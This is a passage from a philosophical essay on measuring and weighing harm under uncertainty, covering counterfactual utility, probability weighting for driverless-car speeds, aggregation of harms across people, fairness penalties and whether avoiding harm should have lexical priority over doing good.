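Gelman illustrates the choice with physical therapy for sciatica. Therapists do different things, some patients have a condition that no therapy could help, and even a suitable patient may not improve. Gelman would treat the patient's underlying condition as fixed but unknown, and a suitable patient's response as partly random. By the same reasoning, an allergy is fixed and a bullet's position after a spin is random.

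It is not obvious why this natural distinction should matter so much to the patient. A person who does not know whether they are allergic and a person who faces a random reaction both have a one-in-five risk of death. If the two risks should be judged differently, the reason has to be that the treatment has definite victims when the allergy is fixed, even though nobody can identify them beforehand.

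Koch, Imai and Strzalecki give the most detailed criticism of the solution in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026). They point out that there are many ways to extend a rule for people who definitely live or die to people who might do either. Gelman and Mikhaeil's version compares the chances of survival with each gun. Another version multiplies the chance of dying with one gun by the chance of living with the other. The two versions agree whenever every chance is 0 or 1, but the second again recommends the deadlier gun because it reintroduces the assumption of independence.

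Koch and colleagues also show that Gelman and Mikhaeil's version gives strange results for mixtures. In that version, a new drug scores half a point if it raises the patient's chance of survival and zero if it lowers that chance. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the patient would live with the drug and die without it, and a 60% chance of the reverse. The patient's chance of survival is then 40% with the drug and 60% without it, so the drug scores zero. A drug certain to kill a patient who would otherwise live also scores zero, although it is clearly worse.

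Measuring how far the chance rises or falls, as in the calculation for the two guns above, avoids this result. But if everyone has the same chances, λ then has no effect on a choice between two options that differ only in survival. The rule always picks the option with the higher survival rate, as ordinary expected utility does. Gelman and Mikhaeil would probably welcome that, but someone who wants to give harm extra weight cannot use λ to do so in these choices.

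### Axioms for caring about what might have been

Koch and colleagues defend what they call counterfactual utility, the kind of utility that Gelman and Mikhaeil argue against. It depends on what would have happened under the other options as well as on what did happen.

Koch and colleagues first argue that the advice about the guns seems more reasonable when applied to medicine. Suppose that 83% of patients survive with standard care and 86% with an experimental drug, the same odds as for the guns. If outcomes under the two treatments are independent, the drug saves 14% of patients and kills another 12% who would have lived with standard care. Koch and colleagues think a doctor might reasonably prefer standard care, either to follow the principle of "do no harm" or for fear of a lawsuit.

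Fear of a lawsuit explains the doctor's choice but doesn't justify it, because it concerns the doctor's own interests. The appeal to "do no harm" is more serious, but it faces the same difficulty as before. No patient knows which group they belong to, and each has a better chance of surviving with the drug, so a patient who cared only about surviving would ask for it.

Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, concedes that intuitions about roulette may not carry over to medicine, but doubts that medical ethics supports the doctor's choice. "First, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath, and Mikhaeil cites research tracing it to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. A similar line in the Hippocratic writings tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads this line as a commitment to each patient, which today includes letting the patient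 weigh the risks, and not as a formula for trading deaths against lives saved. If that is right, the relevant harm aversion is the patient's, and there is little reason to expect it to favour the option with more deaths.

Bail may be a better setting for the argument. Suppose that 5 in 6 defendants would commit no further crime if a judge released them, and 6 in 7 would commit none if the judge jailed them until trial. Jail prevents some crimes, but some people lose their jobs because of it and turn to crime later. If each defendant's two outcomes are independent, jailing 42 defendants prevents six of them from offending and causes five others to offend. A judge could reasonably release them all, on the grounds that the state is more responsible for crimes it causes than for crimes it fails to prevent.

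But the judge does not need a counterfactual utility to reach this decision. Jailing all 42 people reduces the number of offenders by only one, which could easily be too little to justify jailing them under an ordinary utility function that puts some value on liberty. Koch and colleagues themselves note that using an ordinary utility function with a penalty for the new option can also lead to choosing the six-chamber gun.

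Their second argument is mathematical. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between gambles fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy a set of axioms, which Koch and colleagues state as follows:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if they like the first gamble at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, they like the first at least as much as the third.
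- **Independence:** if they prefer one gamble to another, they still prefer it after the same chance of some third gamble is mixed into both.
- **Continuity:** if they prefer a first gamble to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture is worse.

Gelman and Mikhaeil object that counterfactual utilities violate these axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on how each gamble's outcomes are described. Transitivity or independence can fail if the outcomes include only what might actually happen, but all four axioms hold if they also include the act and what would have happened under every other act.

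Koch and colleagues give up a different assumption, which they call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It requires a person to be indifferent between two situations if the act and the chances of each actual outcome are the same in both. For example, if two patients die after receiving the same drug, someone who accepts the assumption has to give both deaths the same utility, even if one patient would have died without the drug and the other would have recovered. Koch and colleagues prove that adding this assumption to the four axioms leads back to ordinary expected utility.

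They also consider a weaker assumption, under which a person may care about the results of every option but not about which results belong to the same patient. Trials can estimate the expected values of such utilities. But when there are only two options, these utilities always rank them the same way as some ordinary utility function, so they cannot express a special aversion to killing someone who would have lived.

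The proof is correct, and it shows that someone can have a counterfactual utility without contradicting themselves. It is weaker support for using one, because almost any pattern of choices becomes consistent if we describe the options in enough detail. As Koch and colleagues say, the result follows immediately from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to longer descriptions of the outcomes.

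Their answer to the tuberculosis circle has this weakness. They say that choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment differs from choosing strong antibiotics over weak ones, because the alternatives differ. On this view, the three preferences concern six different things and do not contradict each other. Yet a hospital that considered one replacement at a time would still go round the circle and pay each fee.

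More practically, Koch and colleagues suggest comparing all three treatments at once. One way is to count, for each patient, how many of the other treatments each one beats. For the six patients in the table, every treatment wins six comparisons, so they tie, as they do on expected utility. Scoring all the options together always rules out circles, but the choice between two treatments can then depend on a third that isn't available to the patient.

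They also use counterfactual utility to explain the Allais paradox. In a version tested by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

No ordinary utility function for money is consistent with both preferences. The first implies that $3,000 is worth more than 80% of what $4,000 is worth. The second pair of gambles has the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four, so the second preference implies that $3,000 is worth less than 80% of what $4,000 is worth.

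Koch and colleagues explain both choices with a formula for regret, in which people feel more pain from missing a large prize than pleasure from winning it. Someone who takes the 80% gamble and wins nothing knows they could have had $3,000 for certain, which makes the certain prize attractive. In the second pair, the gambles are independent, so either choice could end with nothing while the other pays. Missing $4,000 hurts much more than missing $3,000, so people choose the gamble for $4,000.

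The formula fits the choices only if regret is intense. At the lowest setting that Koch and colleagues cite for these two choices, missing out on $4,000 counts as much as losing about $163,000. The explanation also requires the gambles to be independent. If a single draw decided whether either gamble took place, the formula would predict the same preference in both pairs.

Even a model that fit people's choices perfectly would only describe how they choose. In a separate post, *Problems with the "Do no harm" Principle in the Presence of Uncertainty*, Gelman accepts that counterfactual utilities can make sense as psychology but rejects them as a standard for institutional decisions. Koch and colleagues reply that choosing the utility function is not the statistician's job, because it expresses the decision-maker's ethical judgements and legal duties. This division of labour is fair, but a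 hospital that chooses the option with more deaths still has to explain that choice to its patients.

### Rounding small risks to zero

Every total so far has been a sum of harms, with the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. Beckers and colleagues think this sometimes gives unreasonable results. Their example is a company that has to set the speed of its driverless cars.

In their example, a trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. Driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk. Most people drive at the limit anyway, and would want a driverless car to do the same even after learning these figures. The passenger's utility is 1 for arriving quickly, 0.9 for arriving slowly and −1,000,000 for dying. With a default utility of 1, the harm is as follows.

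| What would happen | Probability | Harm at the speed limit | Harm at 80% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal crash at either speed | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A fatal crash only at the speed limit | 1 in 2,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A fatal crash at either speed | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected harm | | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The last kind of crash adds nothing to either column, because neither speed would have saved the passenger. Minimizing expected harm and maximizing expected utility therefore both favour the slower speed. Lowering the default to 0.9 does not help, because arriving slowly then does no harm.

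To match what people choose, Beckers and colleagues replace each probability with a weight:

weighted expected harm = Σ w(P(u)) × harm(u)

Here u is one complete set of background facts, such as those that lead to a crash only at the speed limit, and P(u) is its probability. The function w turns probabilities into weights between 0 and 1. If w leaves the probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected harm. If w rounds one in two million down to 0 and 999,999 in a million up to 1, the weighted expected harm is 0 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the slower speed, so driving at the speed limit now counts as less harmful.

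People sometimes overweight small risks instead of rounding them down. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the extra driving caused a significant rise in deaths. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people tend to underweight rare events when they judge them from experience, because the events have usually never happened to them, and to overweight rare events that they have only read about or have recently suffered. They use the same idea to explain Norcross's circle, a puzzle about headaches and deaths in large populations.

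This is plausible as a description of how people think. Beckers and colleagues also suspect that underweighting could sometimes be justified, because people may accept higher risks from activities they consider part of a normal life, such as driving to the pharmacy, than from living near a factory that produces poisonous gas. But this seems to be a point about benefits. The freedom to drive has a value that living near poisonous gas lacks, and we can include that value in the utilities without pretending the risk is zero.

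Rounding also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the risk. Someone who takes two trips a day for 50 years makes 36,500 trips. If the figures in the example are right, driving at the speed limit on all of them adds almost 2 percentage points to their lifetime risk of dying in a crash. Few people would round that to zero, but the function rounds the added risk of each trip to zero. For a company whose cars make a billion trips, driving at the speed limit means about 500 extra deaths.

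The formula also has a technical problem because it weights each set of background facts separately. Suppose a more detailed model splits the trips without a crash into ten million equally likely combinations of weather and traffic. Each combination is less likely than one in two million, so the function rounds its probability to zero too. The harm of arriving late disappears and the two speeds come out equally harmful, even though nothing about the trips has changed.

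A simpler way to defend driving at the speed limit is to question the utilities. In the example, death is as bad as ten million late arrivals. If death were only as bad as two million, the expected harm at the two speeds would be equal. For a trip that takes 30 minutes at the speed limit, the slower speed adds 7.5 minutes, so two million late arrivals add up to more than 28 years of extra travel for each life saved. A passenger who takes the risk of death fully into account could reasonably think that saving a life is not worth that much extra travel, or that it is well worth it.

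## Adding up harm over people

A bystander who breaks a patient's rib during chest compressions injures the patient for the patient's own good. Suppose instead that a rescuer running to reach a dying stranger knocks over a passer-by and breaks her rib, and the stranger survives unhurt. The passer-by loses 0.1 and the stranger gains 1, so the total gain is 0.9, the same as for the patient, who had both the fracture and the rescue. A plain sum of harms and benefits gives the two acts the same score, although only the passer-by was injured for somebody else's benefit.

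Working out each person's overall harm before adding across people preserves part of the difference between the two cases. The patient's overall harm is zero and the passer-by's is 0.1, so a rule with some harm aversion scores the collision lower. But if one unit of benefit cancels one unit of harm, the two cases again score the same, because the stranger's gain offsets the passer-by's loss.

Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that adding up harms and benefits over people treats them only as carriers of utility, so a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another. He imagines a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the total health risk, but the people who live next to it bear all the risk and get only a small share of the benefits.

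In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), Hansson distinguishes two ways of judging such cases. Under collectivist weighing, the standard method in risk analysis, an option is acceptable if the sum of everyone's benefits outweighs the sum of everyone's risks. Under individualist weighing, the standard method in the ethical review of clinical trials, the benefits to each person must outweigh the risks to that person. Hansson thinks different fields ended up with different methods through habit and social relations, not because anyone had argued for the difference.

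The factory passes the collectivist test and fails the individualist one. So does the collision, yet few people would let a stranger die to spare a passer-by a broken rib. This suggests that the individualist test is too strict to apply everywhere.

### Taking one person's organs to save five

Beckers and colleagues argue that a well-chosen default utility avoids the worst results of summing across people. In their example, Billy is a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Taking Billy's organs would kill him but save the five, so maximizing total utility favours it. Beckers and colleagues set everyone's default at continuing in their current state of health. They conclude that taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody, so minimizing harm rules out killing him.

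Their formula does not support this conclusion if we take the default literally. The patients are alive now and will die without the transplants, so they end up below their current state of health. Suppose that being healthy has a utility of 1, being as ill as the patients are now 0.5, and being dead 0. Leaving Billy alone then harms each patient by min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5, or 2.5 in total for the five patients. Killing Billy harms him by 1. Minimizing total harm therefore favours killing him, as it would for any patient default above 0.2.

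To protect Billy, we have to set the patients' default at death, which is what will happen to them without his organs. That is reasonable, because nobody is entitled to expect a stranger's heart. But Billy's protection then comes entirely from our choice of default. That choice rests on the judgement that Billy may expect to keep his organs and the patients may not expect to receive them, which is most of what we wanted the measure to explain.

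The same default also protects Billy from trivial harms. Suppose the five patients need only some of his blood, and taking it would give him a sore arm. Taking the blood counts as harming Billy slightly, and letting the patients die counts as harming nobody, so a hospital that minimized harm would let them die. Some people would object to taking blood by force, but not because a sore arm is a greater harm than five deaths.

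A rule that trades harm against benefit avoids this result, but it protects Billy less. If the default action is to leave him alone, killing him does 1 unit of harm and 5 units of benefit, so he is safe only if the harm aversion is above 4.

### One death and five million headaches

Adding up small harms leads to a different problem. The philosopher Alastair Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compares three situations:

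- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Many people believe that one death is worse than any number of headaches. They also tend to think the five million risks of death are worse than one death, because they will kill five people on average. Yet they think the headaches are worse than the risks, since people with headaches willingly drive to a pharmacy even though driving can kill them. These three judgements form a circle. Norcross keeps the last two and rejects the first, concluding that enough headaches are worse than a death.

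Beckers and colleagues reply that the circle contains two different risks, one that people overweight and one that they underweight. Norcross describes a city exposed to poisonous gas to make the risks seem worse than a death, and the drive to the pharmacy to make them seem better than headaches.

We can test this reply by using the same risk in both comparisons. Suppose a painkiller causes a fatal reaction in one user in a million. Most people with a bad headache would probably still take it. A regulator who expected the pill to kill five of its five million users might well think that worse than a factory accident that killed one worker. These judgments form the same circle as before, without the gas or driving examples.

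Giving small probabilities more or less weight does not break this version of the circle, as long as the weight is the same each time. Let h be the harm of a headache, D the harm of a death, and w the weight that people give to a one-in-a-million risk. If a headache is worse than the risk, then h > wD. If five million such risks are worse than one death, then 5,000,000 × wD > D. It follows that 5,000,000 × h > D, so five million headaches are worse than one death whatever w is. Two different weights may describe how people think, but a regulator who used them would treat equal risks unequally.

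A better reply is that the three situations differ in who benefits. Someone who takes the painkiller accepts a tiny risk to end their own headache. If one person dies to spare other people headaches, that person gets nothing in return. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) doubts that this matters, because we would still object if the victim were one of the sufferers and lost their headache just before dying. But that victim would be trading their life for a moment's relief, which is a terrible trade, while each painkiller user makes a sensible one. Anyone who accepts this reply has to give up the idea that the total amount of harm determines which situation is worse.

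Norcross also has an argument that does not involve risk. Enough mild headaches seem worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles seem worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation and death. If every step holds and "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to find a step where no number of the lesser injuries is worse than the greater one, or give up transitivity. Most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. Norcross points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, and that most people do not think the government has to impose one.

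### Letting only large claims add up

Some philosophers think we should add up harms in some choices but not in others. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

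*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) sets out the principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more difference the help would make to the person and the worse off the person would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then choose the option that satisfies the relevant claims with the greatest total strength.

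Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100 and a claim to be saved from losing a hand has a strength of 25. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as its strongest competitor. Five people's claims to be saved from losing a hand then outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death, because they are relevant and add up to 125. A claim to be saved from a headache, with a strength of 0.01, is not relevant to a death, so even a billion such claims are not counted against it.

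One rationale for not letting many small harms outweigh a death is based on what people may reasonably want for themselves. Hart reports in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that Voorhoeve thinks it would be impermissible to prefer saving one's own finger to saving another person's life. If nobody with an injured finger could press their claim against a dying person, it is not obvious why a thousand of them together could.

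The philosopher Joe Horton made the main objection in 2018, arguing that views of this kind face a "fatal dilemma". One half of the dilemma is that adding stronger claims to the winning side can make that side lose. We can construct an example with the strengths above, plus 10 for a finger and 80 for total paralysis.

| Choice | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 fingers: 300 | 10 hands: 250 | A |
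| With more people | 30 fingers and 2 lives: 200 | 10 hands and 1 person saved from paralysis: 330 | B |

In the original choice, the fingers are relevant because a finger is two-fifths as important as a hand. Adding the person facing paralysis to option B makes the fingers irrelevant, since the 10 for a finger is less than a fifth of the 80 for paralysis. Option A then scores only 200, for its two lives. The hospital should therefore choose A in the original choice, but B once A would also save two lives and B would also save one person from paralysis.

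Some versions of the view avoid this result. Horton argues that under these versions, two groups can each win against another group, yet lose when the two winners together are compared with the two losers together. A hospital would then make different decisions depending on whether it handled its cases one at a time or together. Hart regards the dilemma as the biggest problem for these views but denies that it is fatal, or even a dilemma. A defender could say that the importance of a claim depends on what it competes with. That may explain why a lost finger stops mattering when somebody on the other side faces paralysis, but it is still hard to explain why also saving two dying people makes option A worse.

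Small risks cause a further difficulty. Suppose we can either save one person from certain death or remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from five million others, and that a claim to be saved from certain death has a strength of 100. If we multiply the strength of each claim by its probability, each of the five million has a claim of 0.0001, which is too weak to be relevant, so we should save the one person and let about five others die. If we instead count the deaths that will occur, five claims of 100 outweigh one. Both calculations use the same principle, but only the second matches the common judgement that the risks are worse than a single death.

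### Concentrating a risk or spreading it out

People also care about how widely a policy spreads its risks, even when the expected number of victims stays the same. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) study this in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, using the example of a group of 100 people, one of whom must suffer a harm. A policymaker can pick Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or hold a lottery among all 100.

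The expected harm is 1 in each case. But people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Heidari and colleagues therefore add up the perceived probabilities, using the kind of weighting that Beckers and colleagues apply to driverless cars. The table gives the totals for a standard weighting function devised by the economist Drazen Prelec, with its curvature parameter set to 0.5.

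| People at risk | Each person's risk | Perceived risk | Total perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 33% | 35% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 12% | 11.7 |

The coin toss has the lowest total. Heidari and colleagues prove that this holds for every curvature of this function when its other parameter, which sets its height, is 1. For larger amounts of harm and other functions of the same general shape, the best policy divides nearly all of the risk equally among a limited group. At most one other person bears a small risk, and everyone else bears none.

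They compare this with two real practices. A few American states once used lethal injection machines with two switches, which two people threw at once. A computer randomly chose which switch delivered the drugs and then erased the record, so each executioner had a 50% chance of having killed the prisoner. The military draft used to leave all eligible men uncertain for years, until the government changed it to call up one age group first.

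Heidari and colleagues say they want to explain such policies, not recommend them. Their evidence for the explanation is thin, because they picked examples that fit and did not test how often policies fail to fit. A simpler explanation for the draft reform is that it let most men stop worrying and plan their lives. If worry is the problem, we can count it as a separate harm without distorting the probability of being drafted.

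The model would be a poor guide to what we should do. Many people would consider the lottery among all 100 the fairest option, but it has by far the highest total. If everyone rounded a 1% risk down to zero, as drivers do with much smaller risks, the lottery would have a perceived harm of zero and become the best option. A company could then reduce the perceived harm of its pollution to zero by spreading it over a whole city, although the same number of people would die.

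Heidari and colleagues leave out cases like Billy's, where concentrating the harm on one person also reduces the total. Hansson describes such a case, in which gas is leaking at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% risk of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he does not. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. Weighting the probabilities does not capture this concern. With the function used in the table, the perceived harm is 0.7 for sending the repairman and 722 for releasing the gas, so the case for sending him looks far stronger.

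### A penalty for singling out a group

Beckers and colleagues propose a more direct way to account for fairness, which is to add a penalty to the total harm. They would feel quite differently about a policy that harmed 1,000 people chosen at random from a population of 100,000 and one that harmed 1,000 people who were all poor African-Americans, even though the total harm is the same.

The modeller lists the groups that a policy should not single out. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β, the modeller adds a penalty α to the total. A group can consist of one person.

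In the gas leak example, suppose that the repairman is a listed group, that a death is a harm of 1, and that β is 0.5. If the manager sends the repairman in, the repairman's expected harm is 0.9 and the average over all 10,001 people is about 0.0001, so the penalty applies.

| | Expected harm | Total with α = 5 | Total with α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the repairman | 0.9 | 5.9 | 20.9 |
| Release the gas | 10 | 10 | 10 |

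With an α of 5, sending the repairman is still the less harmful option. With an α of 20, it is better to release the gas and accept about ten deaths. The result changes when α passes 9.1, so α amounts to a price for treating the repairman unfairly. (Beckers and colleagues also allow α to be so large that avoiding the penalty always comes first.)

The penalty is the same size no matter how badly the group fares. Lowering the repairman's risk from 90% to 55% would leave the penalty unchanged, but lowering it to 45% would remove the penalty. A penalty that grew with the gap between the two averages would avoid this jump.

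The list of groups is a bigger problem. Beckers and colleagues suggest that it could include every set of up to five people, and that the penalty is another way to protect Billy. But the five patients are also a set of five. If their default is their current state of health, leaving Billy alone harms each of them by 0.5, while the average for the town stays close to zero. With a β of 0.4, both options incur the penalty, so it doesn't change the comparison. The total is again 2.5 for leaving Billy alone and 1 for killing him. To protect Billy, we again need a default on which the patients lose nothing by dying.

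The penalty also depends on when we calculate it. Before the draw, a lottery that will kill one person in 100 gives everybody an expected harm of 0.01, so no group is above the average. After the draw, the loser is a group of one with a harm of 1, which is above the average.

### Before and after the outcome is known

Treatment 2, the drug with the undetectable allergy, raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%. Before anyone is treated, it passes Hansson's individualist test, because each patient's risk comes with a larger benefit to that same patient. Afterwards, it looks more like the case of Billy, because out of every 100 patients, 10 have died who would have lived without the drug, and 40 are alive who would have died without it.

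Every patient has reason to want the drug, which supports judging it by what each of them could expect beforehand. But this way of judging depends on how much people know. Suppose six people know that five of them will need a transplant and one will stay healthy, but not which one. A policy of killing the healthy one for organs would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. If we judged the policy at that point, it would be good for everyone, including Billy.

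The economist John Harsanyi defended a similar thought experiment, in which people choose a social order believing they are equally likely to end up in any position in it. Hansson argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk that such experiments help little with real risks, because real uncertainty is of a different kind. That seems right about Billy, since the hospital knows he is the healthy one. But with the drug, nobody knows who has the allergy. If a cheap test for it existed, a doctor who skipped the test could not appeal to the 80% survival rate, because the drug lowers an allergic patient's chance from 50% to zero.

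*Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson, 2007) proposes a way to combine the two points of view. Before deciding, we imagine that one of the possible outcomes has already happened and judge, by our present values, whether the decision was acceptable. A doctor considering Treatment 2 would imagine explaining a patient's death to the family. If the only alternative was no treatment, the doctor could justify the decision by saying that the drug offered the best chance available.

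If Treatment 1 was also available, the family could object that it has the same survival rate and never kills anyone. But whichever treatment is given, 20 in 100 patients die, and the other treatment would have saved 16 of those 20, so equally many families could complain that the other drug would have worked. The families of patients killed by Treatment 2 can add that the drug itself killed their relative, so preferring Treatment 1 means giving that fact some weight beyond the number of deaths.

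The victims of Treatment 2 are hard to compensate, because nobody can tell which 10 of the 20 patients who die would have recovered without it. Hansson describes the same difficulty with a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 people develop leukaemia, and about 10 of them would have developed it anyway, but no doctor can tell which.

That does not mean nobody was harmed. Norcross imagines a president who has condemned two prisoners, Smith and Jones, and decides to spare one. A computer will choose which one at random, but the vice president unplugs it and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, yet unplugging the computer was as bad as killing one person. If compensation is due, one solution is to pay in proportion to the probability of harm. Paying each of the 20 families half the full amount costs the same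 as paying the full amount to the right 10.

Whether compensation is due depends partly on who gained from the risk. Hansson suggests in an encyclopedia entry that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by others, but that this right is overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Such a system may also have to compensate people for inequalities that result from illness and disability. The patients who take Treatment 2 gain from the risk, so their families have a weaker claim against the doctor than the factory's neighbours have against its owners. A fair health system might still support the families.

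The factory could try to meet the individualist test by paying its neighbours in advance. If each of 10,000 people would accept $400 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the factory could pay them $4 million in total and leave everyone better off by their own judgement, with one death expected. Economists use the same arithmetic to value a life at $4 million.

But people accept that price for a small risk to someone unknown, and it does not apply to a death that somebody has chosen. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling points out that we do not let one person shoot another even if the death is worth $10 million to the killer and official estimates value a life at less. The payment also does little for the neighbour who dies, whose family has received the same $400 as everyone else. To treat its neighbours fairly, a factory would need to pay for the risk beforehand and support those who later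 fell ill.

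## Should avoiding harm always come before doing good?

A factory that pays its neighbours to accept a risk treats harm as something a large enough benefit can make up for. If avoiding harm has lexical priority, no benefit is large enough, and benefits matter only when options are equally harmful. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

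### From a heavy weight to an absolute rule

Treatment 2 is better than no treatment only if the harm aversion, λ, is below 3. For any act that does some harm, the break-even λ is the benefit divided by the harm, minus 1.

| Act, compared with not doing it | Benefit | Harm | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | None |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Killing Billy for organs that save five | 5 | 1 | 4 |
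| Chest compressions, with the fracture counted separately | 1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| A vaccine that saves a million people and kills one | 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,999 |

As λ rises, it rules out more of these acts, until only Treatment 1 is left. Lexical priority is the limit of this process. It is stricter than any particular λ, because even someone with a λ of a million would accept a harm for a benefit two million times as large.

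Under lexical priority, a doctor who has only Treatment 2 to offer must leave patients untreated. Of every 100 patients, 50 then die, compared with 20 if they were all treated. The doctor avoids killing 10 people who would have lived, but lets 40 die whom the drug would have saved.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) explains why treating some harms as infinitely bad fails. In his example, three drugs can each cure a patient's fatal disease, but each might trigger a deadly reaction, with a risk of 20%, 1% or one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so all three drugs get the same score and the doctor may pick any of them. Following Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Smith instead gives each option two scores, one for deaths and one for lesser matters such as headaches. The doctor compares the second scores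 only if the first are equal, and so picks the safest drug.

In this example, Smith prioritizes preventing death, whatever the cause. A doctor who did the same would choose Treatment 2, because it results in 20 deaths rather than 50. To justify withholding the drug, we need a reason to think that the 10 deaths it causes matter more than the 40 it prevents.

### Why causing harm might matter more

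One possible reason to put avoiding harm first is the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Richens and colleagues take it to mean that a doctor's duty not to harm patients supersedes the duty to benefit them. Read literally, this gives avoiding harm lexical priority over doing good. The maxim is good advice for doctors who overestimate their treatments, since the benefit of a new treatment is often hoped for rather than known. But this is a reason to estimate benefits carefully, and it does not apply when we already know that a drug saves four people for each one it kills.

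A better argument comes from a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide. The only route that will get you there in time is a narrow path, and someone on it cannot move out of your way. Most people think it would be wrong to run that person over, even though the other five will die if you don't.

A common explanation for why you should stop is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan in arguing that this is not enough, because if you drive on, you kill one person but also actively save five. We also have to assume that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. In the formal work, this corresponds to a λ above 4.

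The distinction between doing and allowing harm is less useful for defending the doctor who withholds Treatment 2. DeGrazia and Millum hold people responsible for a harm if they cause it or have an ethical duty to prevent it. A passing driver may have only a limited duty to save strangers, but a doctor has a duty to treat patients. The doctor is therefore also responsible for the 40 preventable deaths, which are harder to excuse than the deaths of strangers on a beach.

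Strict rules also have a practical justification, because if large enough benefits can justify a harm, people who want to do the harm will exaggerate the benefits. DeGrazia and Millum think reasons against harm can be outweighed, yet they argue for a prohibition of torture. But this practical argument supports strict rules against particular acts that people are likely to abuse, not a general rule that would also stop a doctor from prescribing a useful drug.

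### Stricter does not mean absolute

Foot's case shows at most that killing one person is worse than letting five die. It doesn't settle what to do if the tide threatens five thousand. Many defenders of a strict duty not to harm think that it can be overridden when enough lives are at stake.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. He thought the duty not to harm was stricter than the duty to help, but he called all these duties "prima facie", meaning that each can give way to a weightier one. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) therefore counts Ross among the philosophers who reject lexical priority.

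Tom Beauchamp and James Childress take a similar view in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook first published in 1979. They hold that duties not to harm are usually stricter than duties to help, but they give neither automatic priority. For example, a risk of slight swelling in the arm is no reason to withhold an injection that will save a patient's life.

Absolute rules usually cover something narrower than harm. Huemer's examples include Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit, and Immanuel Kant's view that we must always keep our promises. Someone can accept either rule and still think a doctor may risk harming a patient to cure them.

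### Almost every act carries some risk

Even a narrow absolute rule is hard to apply when we do not know whether an act would break it. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using the example of a skier who is endangering several people. Someone could save them by killing the skier, but does not know whether the skier means any harm. Huemer prefers the example of criminal trials, because almost everyone agrees that punishing innocent people is wrong, while many absolutists would allow killing a skier who endangered others by accident.

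Suppose that it is always wrong to punish an innocent person. Huemer considers three ways to apply this rule to a defendant who is probably guilty:

- If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can never convict anyone.
- If the rule applies only when innocence is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
- If the rule applies above some threshold of risk, two acceptable convictions can add up to an unacceptable pair.

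Suppose the threshold is 1% and two unrelated defendants each have a 0.9% chance of being innocent. A judge may convict either of them, whatever happens to the other. But if the judge convicts both, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person is about 1.8%, which is over the threshold. It seems odd to forbid convicting both when each conviction is permissible regardless of the other.

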